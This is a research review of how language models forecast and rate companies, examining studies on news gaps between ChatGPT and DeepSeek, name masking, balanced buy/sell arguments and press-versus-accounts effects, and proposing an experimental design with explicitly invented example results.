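Cao and colleagues then added summaries of all the Chinese articles about a company to both models' prompts. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by 3.21 RMB relative to DeepSeek's, and its earnings forecasts by 0.38 RMB. With the summaries added, the models no longer differed significantly in their price forecasts, earnings forecasts or the tone of their descriptions. A version with five randomly chosen complete articles gave similar results.

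This is the study's best evidence that news affects a model's judgments, because the researchers changed the news themselves. After the change, ChatGPT's price forecasts were 0.80 RMB lower than DeepSeek's. That gap was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval, from about −2.5 to +0.9, does not rule out a difference between the models.

The published results for descriptions are also inconsistent. In one analysis, the remaining difference in tone is +0.01. The other implies −0.28, because its initial difference is 0.11 and its estimated effect of the news is −0.40. The two analyses agree on prices and earnings.

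DeepSeek's forecasts barely moved, and the average price changed by only 0.002 RMB. Cao and colleagues infer that DeepSeek already had the information. The standard error is also 0.002, which suggests that the forecast for a typical company changed by no more than a few tenths of an RMB. That is surprisingly little for a model given dozens of news summaries, even familiar ones, so other researchers should check the result before relying on it.

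The paper also tries to determine whether the Chinese news was missing from ChatGPT's training data or was included but had little influence. It argues that if the news was included, adding it to the prompt would remove only part of the difference, because it would compete with what ChatGPT had already learned. But a model may rely more on the text in its prompt than on something it learned only weakly in training, so the difference could disappear in either case.

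Letting both models search the web reduced the price difference by 78%, to 0.53 RMB, and the earnings difference by 74%. Cao and colleagues take this as further evidence of missing information. However, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, after the date of the forecast, so the models could have found the actual share prices for December 2024. The paper doesn't say that the researchers blocked later pages. Giving the models dated articles is a cleaner test.

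### American and invented companies

To check whether ChatGPT rates all companies more favorably than DeepSeek does, Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5,844 American companies. Both models had probably been trained on plenty of news about these companies. ChatGPT's price and earnings forecasts were slightly lower than DeepSeek's, and its descriptions slightly more positive, but none of the differences was significant.

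DeepSeek was not more optimistic about American companies, as it should have been if each model simply favoured foreign ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek had access to English-language news as well as Chinese, and mention allegations that it was trained partly on ChatGPT's output. ChatGPT would not have had the same access to Chinese news.

Another possibility is that Chinese names trigger optimistic answers from ChatGPT, perhaps because of its tuning. When the researchers tested 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, ChatGPT's price forecasts were 0.23 RMB lower than DeepSeek's. The interval for this difference, about −0.8 to +0.4, excludes a gap as large as the 2.42 RMB for real companies. Chinese-sounding names alone therefore don't seem to explain the optimism.

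### Bohui Zhang's objections

In June 2026, the finance researcher Bohui Zhang discussed the paper at a conference in Singapore. In his slides, Zhang (2026) calls the evidence convincing but raises several problems. The paper predates the talk, so it contains no direct reply, but some of its tests are relevant to his points.

DeepSeek's accuracy may be luck, because all the main forecasts are for a single date. The two main Chinese share indexes rose by 12.9% and 17.6% in the second half of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. DeepSeek's average forecast was close to the actual average, but it might have been much too high if the market had not risen. Cao and colleagues also asked for forecasts of prices in June 2025, and ChatGPT's were again higher, by 1.85 RMB, but these only extend the forecast from the same starting point. Zhang suggests repeating the test over time to see how each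 model's forecasts change after major news.

He also asks whether other American and Chinese models would differ in the same way. With one model from each country, any difference between ChatGPT and DeepSeek can look like a difference between the United States and China. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* gave leading models the same investment problem in the languages of 21 countries, and found that the advice depended on the model and hardly at all on the country. The paper comparing ChatGPT and DeepSeek tested only one other model, GPT-5 nano, a smaller OpenAI model that was 1.66 RMB more optimistic than DeepSeek. It didn't test a second Chinese model, so the pattern could be specific to DeepSeek. Testing several models from each country would help, and the evidence would be stronger if the news gap also explained differences between models from the same country.

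Zhang asks what it means for a model to forecast the earnings of an invented company. If models can do this without any information about the company, their forecasts for real companies may also contain a lot of guesswork. This is consistent with the explanation based on missing news. Two models can make similar guesses about an invented company but differ about a real one because only one has information about it.

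Zhang also asks how invented companies could have the financial data that the regression uses. According to their slides, Wang and colleagues gave 100 real companies false names, so the financial data presumably belong to the real companies. Those data don't show how the models judged the false names, but again they can't change the average difference.

Zhang also suggests that DeepSeek has more Chinese users, whose feedback may have made it better calibrated for Chinese companies. The result for invented companies is evidence against general optimism about Chinese names, but feedback could still have taught DeepSeek facts about particular companies. ChatGPT may have advantages elsewhere. Zhang suggests testing Chinese companies under American sanctions, because American media may cover them better.

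### Tone, facts or old share prices

The added articles contained facts as well as tone. An article about falling profits might include the actual profit, a forecast for the year and the current share price, and any of these could change a model's answer even if the language were neutral. Zhang makes a similar point about the news gap, which may exist because the two countries' media cover different companies, report different facts about the same company, or interpret the same facts differently. Only the last is mainly about tone.

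The share price is a particular concern because the published prompts don't include the current one, so ChatGPT has to recall or estimate it before making a forecast. Zhang calculates that DeepSeek's average error was 8.83 RMB, or 42.5% of the average forecast. Using each company's June price as the forecast would probably have produced a smaller error, which suggests that even DeepSeek, the more accurate model, often lacked that price.

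Outdated prices could explain much of the pattern in the share-price forecasts. Chinese shares fell a long way between 2021 and mid-2024, so a model relying on older prices would tend to forecast too high, especially for companies that had since had bad news. For companies with recent good news, the older price might be too low, and the forecasts would look pessimistic. Articles that mention a recent price would correct both errors. Outdated prices can't explain the rosier descriptions, but those had little relationship with the news gaps.

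As a simple test, a researcher could put the current share price and the latest accounts in both models' prompts, without any news. If the difference disappeared, the tone of the news would not be needed to explain it. If the difference disappeared only after the researcher added articles without figures, tone would be a more likely cause.

Even if tone did move ChatGPT's forecasts, that would not show that models put press before performance. DeepSeek, which had probably learned more of the bad news, made better forecasts than ChatGPT. After ChatGPT received the Chinese articles, its average price forecast fell from about 22.0 to 18.8 RMB, closer to the actual average of 19.3. The paper doesn't report the errors for individual companies after the change, but the fuller news seems to have helped, so it probably contained information about later prices.

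Researchers could test whether bad press can override good results by taking the companies in the same data with strong accounts but bad Chinese press, and comparing each model's forecasts with later earnings. If DeepSeek underestimated these companies more than ChatGPT did, its knowledge of the bad press would have made its judgment worse. The published averages can't show this because they also include companies whose bad press was a fair warning.

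### Human analysts after ChatGPT's release

Cao and colleagues also looked for signs that human analysts were adopting the same bias. They compared earnings forecasts for Chinese companies by analysts at American and Chinese brokerages, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They measured optimism as the forecast minus actual earnings, divided by the share price.

After the release, both groups' forecasts became less optimistic, by 1.27% of the share price for Chinese analysts and 0.87% for American analysts. The difference of 0.4% of the share price is about 0.05 RMB of earnings for a share worth 12 RMB.

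The shift was also larger for companies with a bigger gap in negative news and smaller for companies with a bigger gap in positive news, as with ChatGPT's forecasts.

This is weak evidence that ChatGPT influenced the analysts, because nobody knows which of them used it. Cao and colleagues call it only suggestive. China also lifted most of its strict Covid restrictions in December 2022, which could have affected the two groups' forecasts differently. The researchers found no significant shift in forecasts for American companies, but their estimate, 0.26% of the share price with a standard error of 1.3%, is too imprecise to rule out a shift several times larger than the one for Chinese companies.

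### State media and opinions about governments

Researchers can also change the news a model is trained on, which tests parametric knowledge more directly than adding articles to a prompt. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this with news about governments in a study that *Nature* published in May 2026. According to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), they gave an open model extra training on Chinese state-scripted news, and its answers became more favourable to the government than after extra training on other Chinese text. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers report that when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model answered yes before the extra training and no afterwards. The effect was stronger in Chinese than in English. They warn that recently added documents influence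 a model more, so the same articles might matter less in ordinary training. The content of the news must have mattered, because other Chinese text had a smaller effect, but that content included both claims about the government and a favourable tone. The experiment also didn't test opinions of companies or compare the influence of press with that of performance.

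## Changing what the model is told about a company

Changing one part of a prompt while keeping the rest the same can show what causes a model's answer, which a correlation across companies can't. Researchers have hidden companies' names, given models balanced arguments for and against a stock, and varied whether a model receives financial accounts or news. None of these experiments tests every combination of good or bad press with strong or weak accounts, but together they show how to build one that does.

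### Hiding the company's name

*Name masking* means removing a company's name from a text to see whether the model's judgment changes. Nakagawa and colleagues tried this with the earnings summaries that companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange published from 2019 to 2023. They asked seven models, all since superseded, to rate the performance described in each text from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). One prompt named the company and the other did not. The bias is the difference between the two scores:

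$$\beta = s_{\text{named}} - s_{\text{unnamed}}$$

The table gives the share of texts for which naming the company changed the score. Nearly all the changes were of one point.

| Model | Score rose | Score fell | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 5% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7% | 4% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 5% | 13% |
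| Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 16% | 19% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Nakagawa and colleagues report a share of about 10% to 20% for each model, but their own counts give 33% for GPT-3.5 and 3% for Qwen2-7B. Qwen2-7B produced usable pairs of scores for fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 10,000 texts. They also suggest that better models show less bias. GPT-4o changed its scores less often than GPT-3.5, but the lightweight Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its scores less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

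Some of these changes may be random variation between runs. If a model rated a text 4 in 90% of runs and 3 in the other 10%, two runs of an identical prompt would differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, the same as GPT-4o's figure. Nakagawa and colleagues mention neither repeat runs nor a temperature setting in describing their method, so it's unclear how much of each figure is noise.

Noise should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, which is close to what happened with GPT-3.5. But naming the company raised GPT-4o's scores almost three times as often as it lowered them, and lowered Claude 3 Haiku's scores more than five times as often as it raised them. Noise can't explain these imbalances, though the slightly different wording of the two prompts might. Repeating the test with an invented company name would show whether the real names mattered.

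The masking may also have been incomplete. The printed prompts differ only in the instruction above the text, and the example, taken from Nissan's results, still contains the word "Nissan". If names stayed in the texts, the models could identify the company in both versions, and the test would understate the effect of the name.

Nakagawa and colleagues also compared the companies whose scores rose with those whose scores fell. The companies that GPT-3.5 marked up were smaller on average than those it marked down, at −2.02 and −1.80 on a measure where a lower number means a smaller company. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that GPT-3.5 was biased against smaller companies. The other six models marked up companies that were larger on average than those they marked down, though in most cases only slightly. GPT-4o tended to mark up companies whose shares had recently done well, while GPT-3.5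 tended to mark up those whose shares had done badly.

If the name gave the models useful knowledge about a company, shares of the companies they marked up should have later outperformed shares of those they marked down. Nakagawa and colleagues compared the two groups over four periods for each of the seven models. Three of the 28 differences were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce.

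### Swapping one name for another

Swapping one company's name for another is a cleaner test than adding a name, because the rest of the prompt stays the same. In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2024) inserted the names of 600 listed companies in turn into 24 Chinese news items. They asked 23 models, now outdated, to score each version from −10 to +10. A model that judged only the news would give an item the same score for every company.

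Most models' scores varied with the company's name, but not because of company size. The correlation between score and market value was below 0.1 for every model. Some models scored some industries differently. FinQwen, a version of Qwen trained on financial text, consistently gave lower scores to steel companies and banks.

Zhou and colleagues then tried several ways of making five of the models more consistent. The table gives the variance of a model's scores for the same news item, so lower is better.

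| Model | Real names | Names replaced | Real names, with reasoning before the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 5.38 |
| ChatGLM3-Turbo | 1.07 | 1.01 | 5.67 |
| MiniCPM-2B | 1.41 | 1.39 | 7.04 |
| Xuanyuan2-6B | 14.00 | 1.24 | 6.67 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 28.11 | 12.69 | 12.66 |

Replacing the names removed 91% of the variance for Xuanyuan2-6B and 55% for Baichuan2-7B, but made almost no difference for the other three models. If the researchers used the same neutral label for every company, all the prompts for an item became identical, and any remaining variance was noise. In that case, the names had added almost nothing to the other three models' scores.

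Asking the models to reason before answering helped the two erratic ones but made the other three much less consistent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in consistency to the longer answers, which give a model more chances to drift.

### When a name carries useful information

A score can reasonably change with the company's name. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of an announcement that would suggest deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but disciplined cost management at a highly profitable technology company, so a good analyst would want to know which company made it.

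When a prompt names a company, the model can use what it learned about that company in training, which can include both its results and its press. Masking the name removes both, so it can't show which one affected the score. A researcher can test this by adding the company's accounts to both the named and the masked prompt. If the two scores then agree, the model was probably using the name to recall the company's results. If a gap remains, and it favours companies with good press over equally familiar ones with bad press, the tone of the press is the likelier explanation.

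### Equal arguments for buying and selling

Lee and colleagues kept the company names and balanced the evidence instead. They chose 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500 for five years and had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent 3,416 arguments for buying or selling the stocks. Each argument predicted a 5% rise or fall in the share price. Six other models then received equal numbers of arguments on both sides and had to answer "buy" or "sell". Each model answered ten times per stock, with the arguments in random order. Because both sides had the same number of arguments and predicted price changes of the same size, the researchers attribute a consistent choice to what the model had learned about the company in training.

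They calculated a preference score for each stock:

$$\pi = \left|\frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{10}\right|$$

The score is 0.8 for nine buys and one sell or for one buy and nine sells, because the vertical bars remove the sign. It therefore shows how strongly a model favours one choice, but not which one. Even a model that chose by coin toss would average about 0.25, because ten tosses often don't split evenly.

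| Companies by market value | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-24B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest quarter | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Second quarter | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Third quarter | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Smallest quarter | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The scores suggest that some models' judgments of larger companies are more settled, which fits the evidence that models have more knowledge of those companies. Lee and colleagues describe the pattern as a preference for large companies, but the scores don't establish a preference, because DeepSeek-V3 would also score 0.86 if it firmly rejected most large companies. The difference between the highest and lowest groups was significant for the first four models in the table but not for Mistral or GPT-4.1.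 Picking the two most extreme groups after seeing the results also makes a significant difference easier to find.

The arguments are another possible cause. If Gemini wrote a more convincing case for buying one company than for selling it, a model could answer "buy" ten times without knowing anything about the company. Random order doesn't control for this, but showing the same arguments with the company's name masked would.

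### Stronger evidence against the first choice

Next, Lee and colleagues strengthened the case against each model's initial judgment and measured the *flip rate*, the share of trials in which the model changed that judgment. In one test, they gave more arguments against the judgment than for it, such as three against two. Models given only opposing arguments flipped nearly every time. Adding even a few supporting arguments lowered the flip rate sharply, even though opposing arguments still outnumbered them. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest preference scores, were especially unlikely to flip.

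The other test used equal numbers of arguments but made the opposing ones predict a bigger price change. At the strongest setting, a model that leaned towards buying received predictions of a 5% rise and a 15% fall. These average to a 5% fall, so a model that gave them equal weight should switch every time. Most of the models switched in fewer than 60% of trials.

That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that ignored the arguments and answered at random would also abandon its first choice about half the time. A model might also reasonably give little weight to a bigger prediction that came with no better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched most readily. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because it began with the weakest preference. It also comes from the same family as the model that wrote the arguments, which might have made them more persuasive to it.

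The probabilities behind the answers are better evidence that earlier knowledge mattered. Lee and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy:

$$H = -p_{\text{buy}}\log_2 p_{\text{buy}} - p_{\text{sell}}\log_2 p_{\text{sell}}$$

Entropy is 1 when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. With balanced arguments, DeepSeek-V3 had low entropy and GPT-4.1 had high entropy. When most of the arguments opposed the model's preference, DeepSeek-V3 became less certain and GPT-4.1 more certain. One would expect this if DeepSeek-V3 had a strong view that conflicted with the new evidence and GPT-4.1 did not.

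These results may not hold for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Lee and colleagues note that these models could compare the predicted percentages and pick the larger one.

### Recent winners and recent losers

Lee and colleagues also paired opposing arguments from two investment styles. A *momentum* argument favours shares that have recently done well, and a *contrarian* argument favours shares that have done badly and may recover. They used the momentum argument as the case for buying and the contrarian argument as the case for selling in half of the trials, and swapped the two in the other half.

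All six models chose the contrarian argument more often, and the difference was statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1. Qwen3 had by far the largest difference in win rates, 68 percentage points, but the statistical support for it was weaker than for Llama 4 Scout's 29-point difference. This may be because the number of usable answers differed between models.

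A model that followed the trend would have favored momentum, so these results count against trend-following as an explanation of company rankings. They are weaker evidence about the press, because the arguments concerned share prices, and a company's shares can fall while its coverage stays positive. A model trained on investment writing may also favor contrarian arguments just because they sound more thoughtful.

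### Giving GPT-4 accounts, news or both

An experiment that varies the type of evidence comes closer to the main question. In *AI in Investment Analysis*, Papasotiriou, Sood and colleagues at JPMorgan (2024) had an early version of GPT-4 rate the companies in the S&P 500 every month from January 2022 to June 2024. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. The researchers always gave it the company's name and recent share performance, and added different combinations of quarterly accounts, summaries of the past month's news, and a score from −5 to 5 for the tone of that news.

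GPT-4 rated companies on a five-point scale from Strong Sell (−2) to Strong Buy (2). To check the ratings, Papasotiriou and colleagues divided the companies into five equal groups by their later share returns. A company in the top fifth should have been rated Strong Buy, so a rating of Hold (0) counted as an error of 2.

The average error depends partly on how cautious the ratings are. A Strong Buy unrelated to later returns misses by 2.0 on average, a Moderate Buy by 1.4 and a Hold by 1.2. Weighting these errors by how often GPT-4 gave each rating shows what its average error would have been if it had assigned the same ratings at random. The last column of the table shows this comparison, which is approximate because the published rating shares are rounded and cover all time horizons, while the errors average the results for 3, 6 and 12 months.

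| Information added to recent share performance | Strong Buy ratings | Average error | Error if ratings were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| News summaries | 23% | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| News tone scores | 22% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Accounts | 13% | 1.42 | 1.46 |
| Accounts and news tone scores | 14% | 1.42 | 1.46 |

Only the versions with accounts did better than random ratings, and only by about 0.04. News raised the average error because it led GPT-4 to give more extreme ratings, not because it made GPT-4 worse at telling good stocks from bad ones. Every version did worse than rating every company Hold, which would have given an error of 1.20.

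The same comparison weakens the paper's claim that GPT-4 outperformed human analysts, whose average error was 1.57. The analysts gave a Strong Buy 43% of the time, and ratings assigned at random in the same proportions as theirs would have had an average error of about 1.61. The analysts therefore improved on chance by about as much as GPT-4 did when it was given accounts.

Papasotiriou and colleagues conclude that leaving out the news often improves the ratings. This was true when GPT-4 was given only share performance, but when it also had the company's accounts, adding the tone of the news barely changed the error. The benefit of leaving out the news also depends on the time horizon, since ratings over one month were most accurate when GPT-4 was given news summaries.

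GPT-4's three-month ratings correlated at 0.48 with its own reading of the company's news when it had the summaries, and at 0.47 with the tone scores when it had those instead. The ratings correlated much more weakly with the tone of news about the whole industry. Share performance could explain some of the link with company news, since GPT-4 always had that information too. But it can't explain why adding news raised the proportion of Strong Buy ratings by about nine percentage points.

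The accounts seem to have reduced this influence. Adding the tone scores raised the share of Strong Buys from 14% to 22% when the model didn't have the accounts, but only from 13% to 14% when it did. This suggests that a model relies less on press tone when it has a company's results. It is far from proof, because raising some companies' ratings and lowering others' would leave the overall share unchanged. Also, no version combined the accounts with the news summaries, so the accounts were tested only against two tone scores, one for the company and one for its industry.

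### Models that search for their own evidence

Current chatbots can find company news and accounts themselves. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a study for Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with live web access. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the chatbots scored 35 large Spanish companies on how likely their shares were to beat the market over the next month.

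The researchers compared a simple question with a structured prompt that fixed the weight of each type of evidence. News sentiment counted for 12% of the score, analysts' opinions for 3%, and growth and financial health together for 35%. In a third version, a person also corrected mistakes in the chatbot's answers. To test the effect of official company filings, they averaged the original score with a separate one based on the filings.

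The table gives the monthly return, above the market's, of a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring companies and bet against the five lowest. It leaves out Gemini because the free version couldn't read the filings when the study began.

| Prompt | Without filings | With filings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Structured prompt | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Structured prompt with human corrections | 3.1% | 2.0% |

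Filings improved results with the simple question but not with the more detailed prompts. When DeepSeek, which often failed to process long filings, was excluded, they also improved results with the structured prompt, from 1.9% to 2.7%, but not with the corrected version. With only ten months of returns, any of these differences could be luck. Filings also carry some tone, because companies write them and the set included ordinary corporate announcements as well as accounts.

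A chatbot can appear to ignore a company's performance when it has used the wrong figures or misunderstood them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recorded several such mistakes. One chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, instead of those of the Spanish company Amadeus IT Group. Another reported an overall score of 0.71 when the weights it was given produced 0.56. Some treated a low share price relative to earnings as a bad sign, although they had been prompted to look for cheap shares. Such errors became less common over the ten months but had not disappeared by January 2026.

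### Different readings of the same headline

Models can also disagree about whether a piece of news is good or bad. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024 to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, and to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure service. Each prompt named the company and asked the model to score, from 0 to 100, how the headline would affect the company's share price over the next day, week and month.

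In one example, the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture and switched to a licensing deal. Four of the six systems, including the OpenAI model on Azure, rated this as good for the next day's share price. Google's model and the other OpenAI model rated it as bad, so two models from the same developer can rate the same headline differently.

The models' scores for a headline had an average standard deviation of 8.4 points for the next day and 14.6 for the next week. The weekly figure is about what would result if three models scored a headline 27 points higher than the other three. For the next day, the models disagreed more about bad news than good news.

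Cheng and colleagues argue that the models disagree because they reason differently, not because of noise. For the most disputed headlines, the researchers compared the causes each model gave in its explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.39 when two models agreed about the effect and 0.30 when they disagreed. But each model wrote its explanation after its verdict, so different verdicts would produce different explanations even if the verdicts were partly random. Setting the temperature to zero should have limited the randomness, but repeat runs would be a better check.

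A researcher can miss the influence of the press on a model's company rankings if the two disagree about whether coverage is favourable. Suppose the researcher classes the coverage of a restructuring as bad press, but the model treats it as a sign of good management and ranks the company highly. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the coverage had not influenced the ranking. Researchers should therefore ask the model, in a separate conversation, how favourable the coverage is.

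### Crossing press with accounts

A direct test would independently vary a company's press, its financial accounts and whether its name is masked. Each company would have eight versions, combining good or bad press, strong or weak accounts, and a real or masked name. The model would compare each version with the same rival, whose press and accounts are average, and answer "Which company is better run?"

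The two summaries of press coverage should be the same length and cover the same topics, such as customer service and the chief executive, but one should be favourable and the other unfavourable. Neither should mention profits, because that would repeat the accounts. The accounts should give return on assets, margin, growth and cash flow, with the industry median for each. The summaries and the accounts should describe a period after the model's training cutoff, so that they don't contradict what the model learned in training about a named company.

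The press and the accounts also need to be similarly strong evidence. A mildly critical article is much weaker evidence than a huge loss, so a comparison of their effects would reflect the materials more than the model. A fair choice is to set both press and accounts one standard deviation above or below the industry average, using the indexes described earlier.

The invented results below show how often a model might choose the company over its rival.

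| Press | Accounts | Name masked | Real name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | 90% | 85% |
| Good | Weak | 40% | 60% |
| Bad | Strong | 75% | 70% |
| Bad | Weak | 20% | 45% |

To find the effect of the press, the researcher compares good with bad press for each type of accounts and averages the two differences. With the company's name masked, the differences are 15 and 20 percentage points, which average 17.5. The effect of the accounts, calculated the same way, is the average of 50 and 55 points, or 52.5. Performance therefore affects this model's judgments three times as much as press does when the name is masked. With real names, the effect of the press is 15 points and the effect of the accounts falls to 25. The name has therefore replaced much of the influence of the accounts, while the press in the prompt matters about as much as before.

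To find out what the model associates with the names, the researcher can calculate how much each real name raises or lowers the company's chances, then check whether this effect depends on the company's actual press, results or coverage volume before the training cutoff. Adding invented names as a third option would separate the effect of a familiar name from the effect of having any name. This matters because models strongly favoured real brands over invented ones when the products were identical.

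A few additions make the results easier to trust:

- **Repeat each prompt.** With 60 companies, eight versions, two orders and five repeats, the experiment needs 4,800 answers for each model.
- **Test the model's reading.** Ask separately which summary is more favourable and which accounts are stronger. If the model gets these wrong, its choices don't show how it weighs press against performance.
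- **Separate tone from events.** Bad service is a legitimate reason to think a company is badly run. A further pair of summaries should describe the same events in friendly and hostile language, so that only the tone differs.

This experiment tests how a model uses evidence in its prompt, which may affect its answers differently from news it learned in training. The same caveat applies to the Chinese news that researchers added to ChatGPT's prompts. A model could weigh the supplied accounts sensibly and still rank companies by reputation when it answers from memory.

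### Ways to reduce the influence of the press

Supplying a company's accounts is the best-supported change. The accounts were the only addition that made GPT-4's stock ratings better than random ones, and they seemed to limit the effect of news tone. They also helped chatbots that can search the web, when the question was simple. Pasting in the figures, with their dates and the industry median, is safer than having a chatbot search for them, because chatbots sometimes find the wrong company or year.

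Masking the company's name makes sense when the prompt already contains all the information the model needs, as when it scores an earnings report. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, masking made the two most erratic models much more consistent and did little harm in the others. Masking is a poor choice when the meaning of the news depends on the company's situation, unless the prompt describes that situation. A model may also infer which company it is from details such as its products or exact revenue, so these may need masking too.

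There is less direct evidence that asking about performance and reputation separately helps. Changing the wording alone may not be enough, since telling the models in the Qwen study to judge by fundamentals barely changed their preferences. It is probably better to ask in two separate conversations, one with only the company's accounts and the other with only its press coverage.

Asking models to reason step by step made three of the five in Zhou's test less consistent, so it is not a reliable substitute for any of these. Asking several models can show that a judgment is uncertain, but even when they agree, they may all favor companies with good press.
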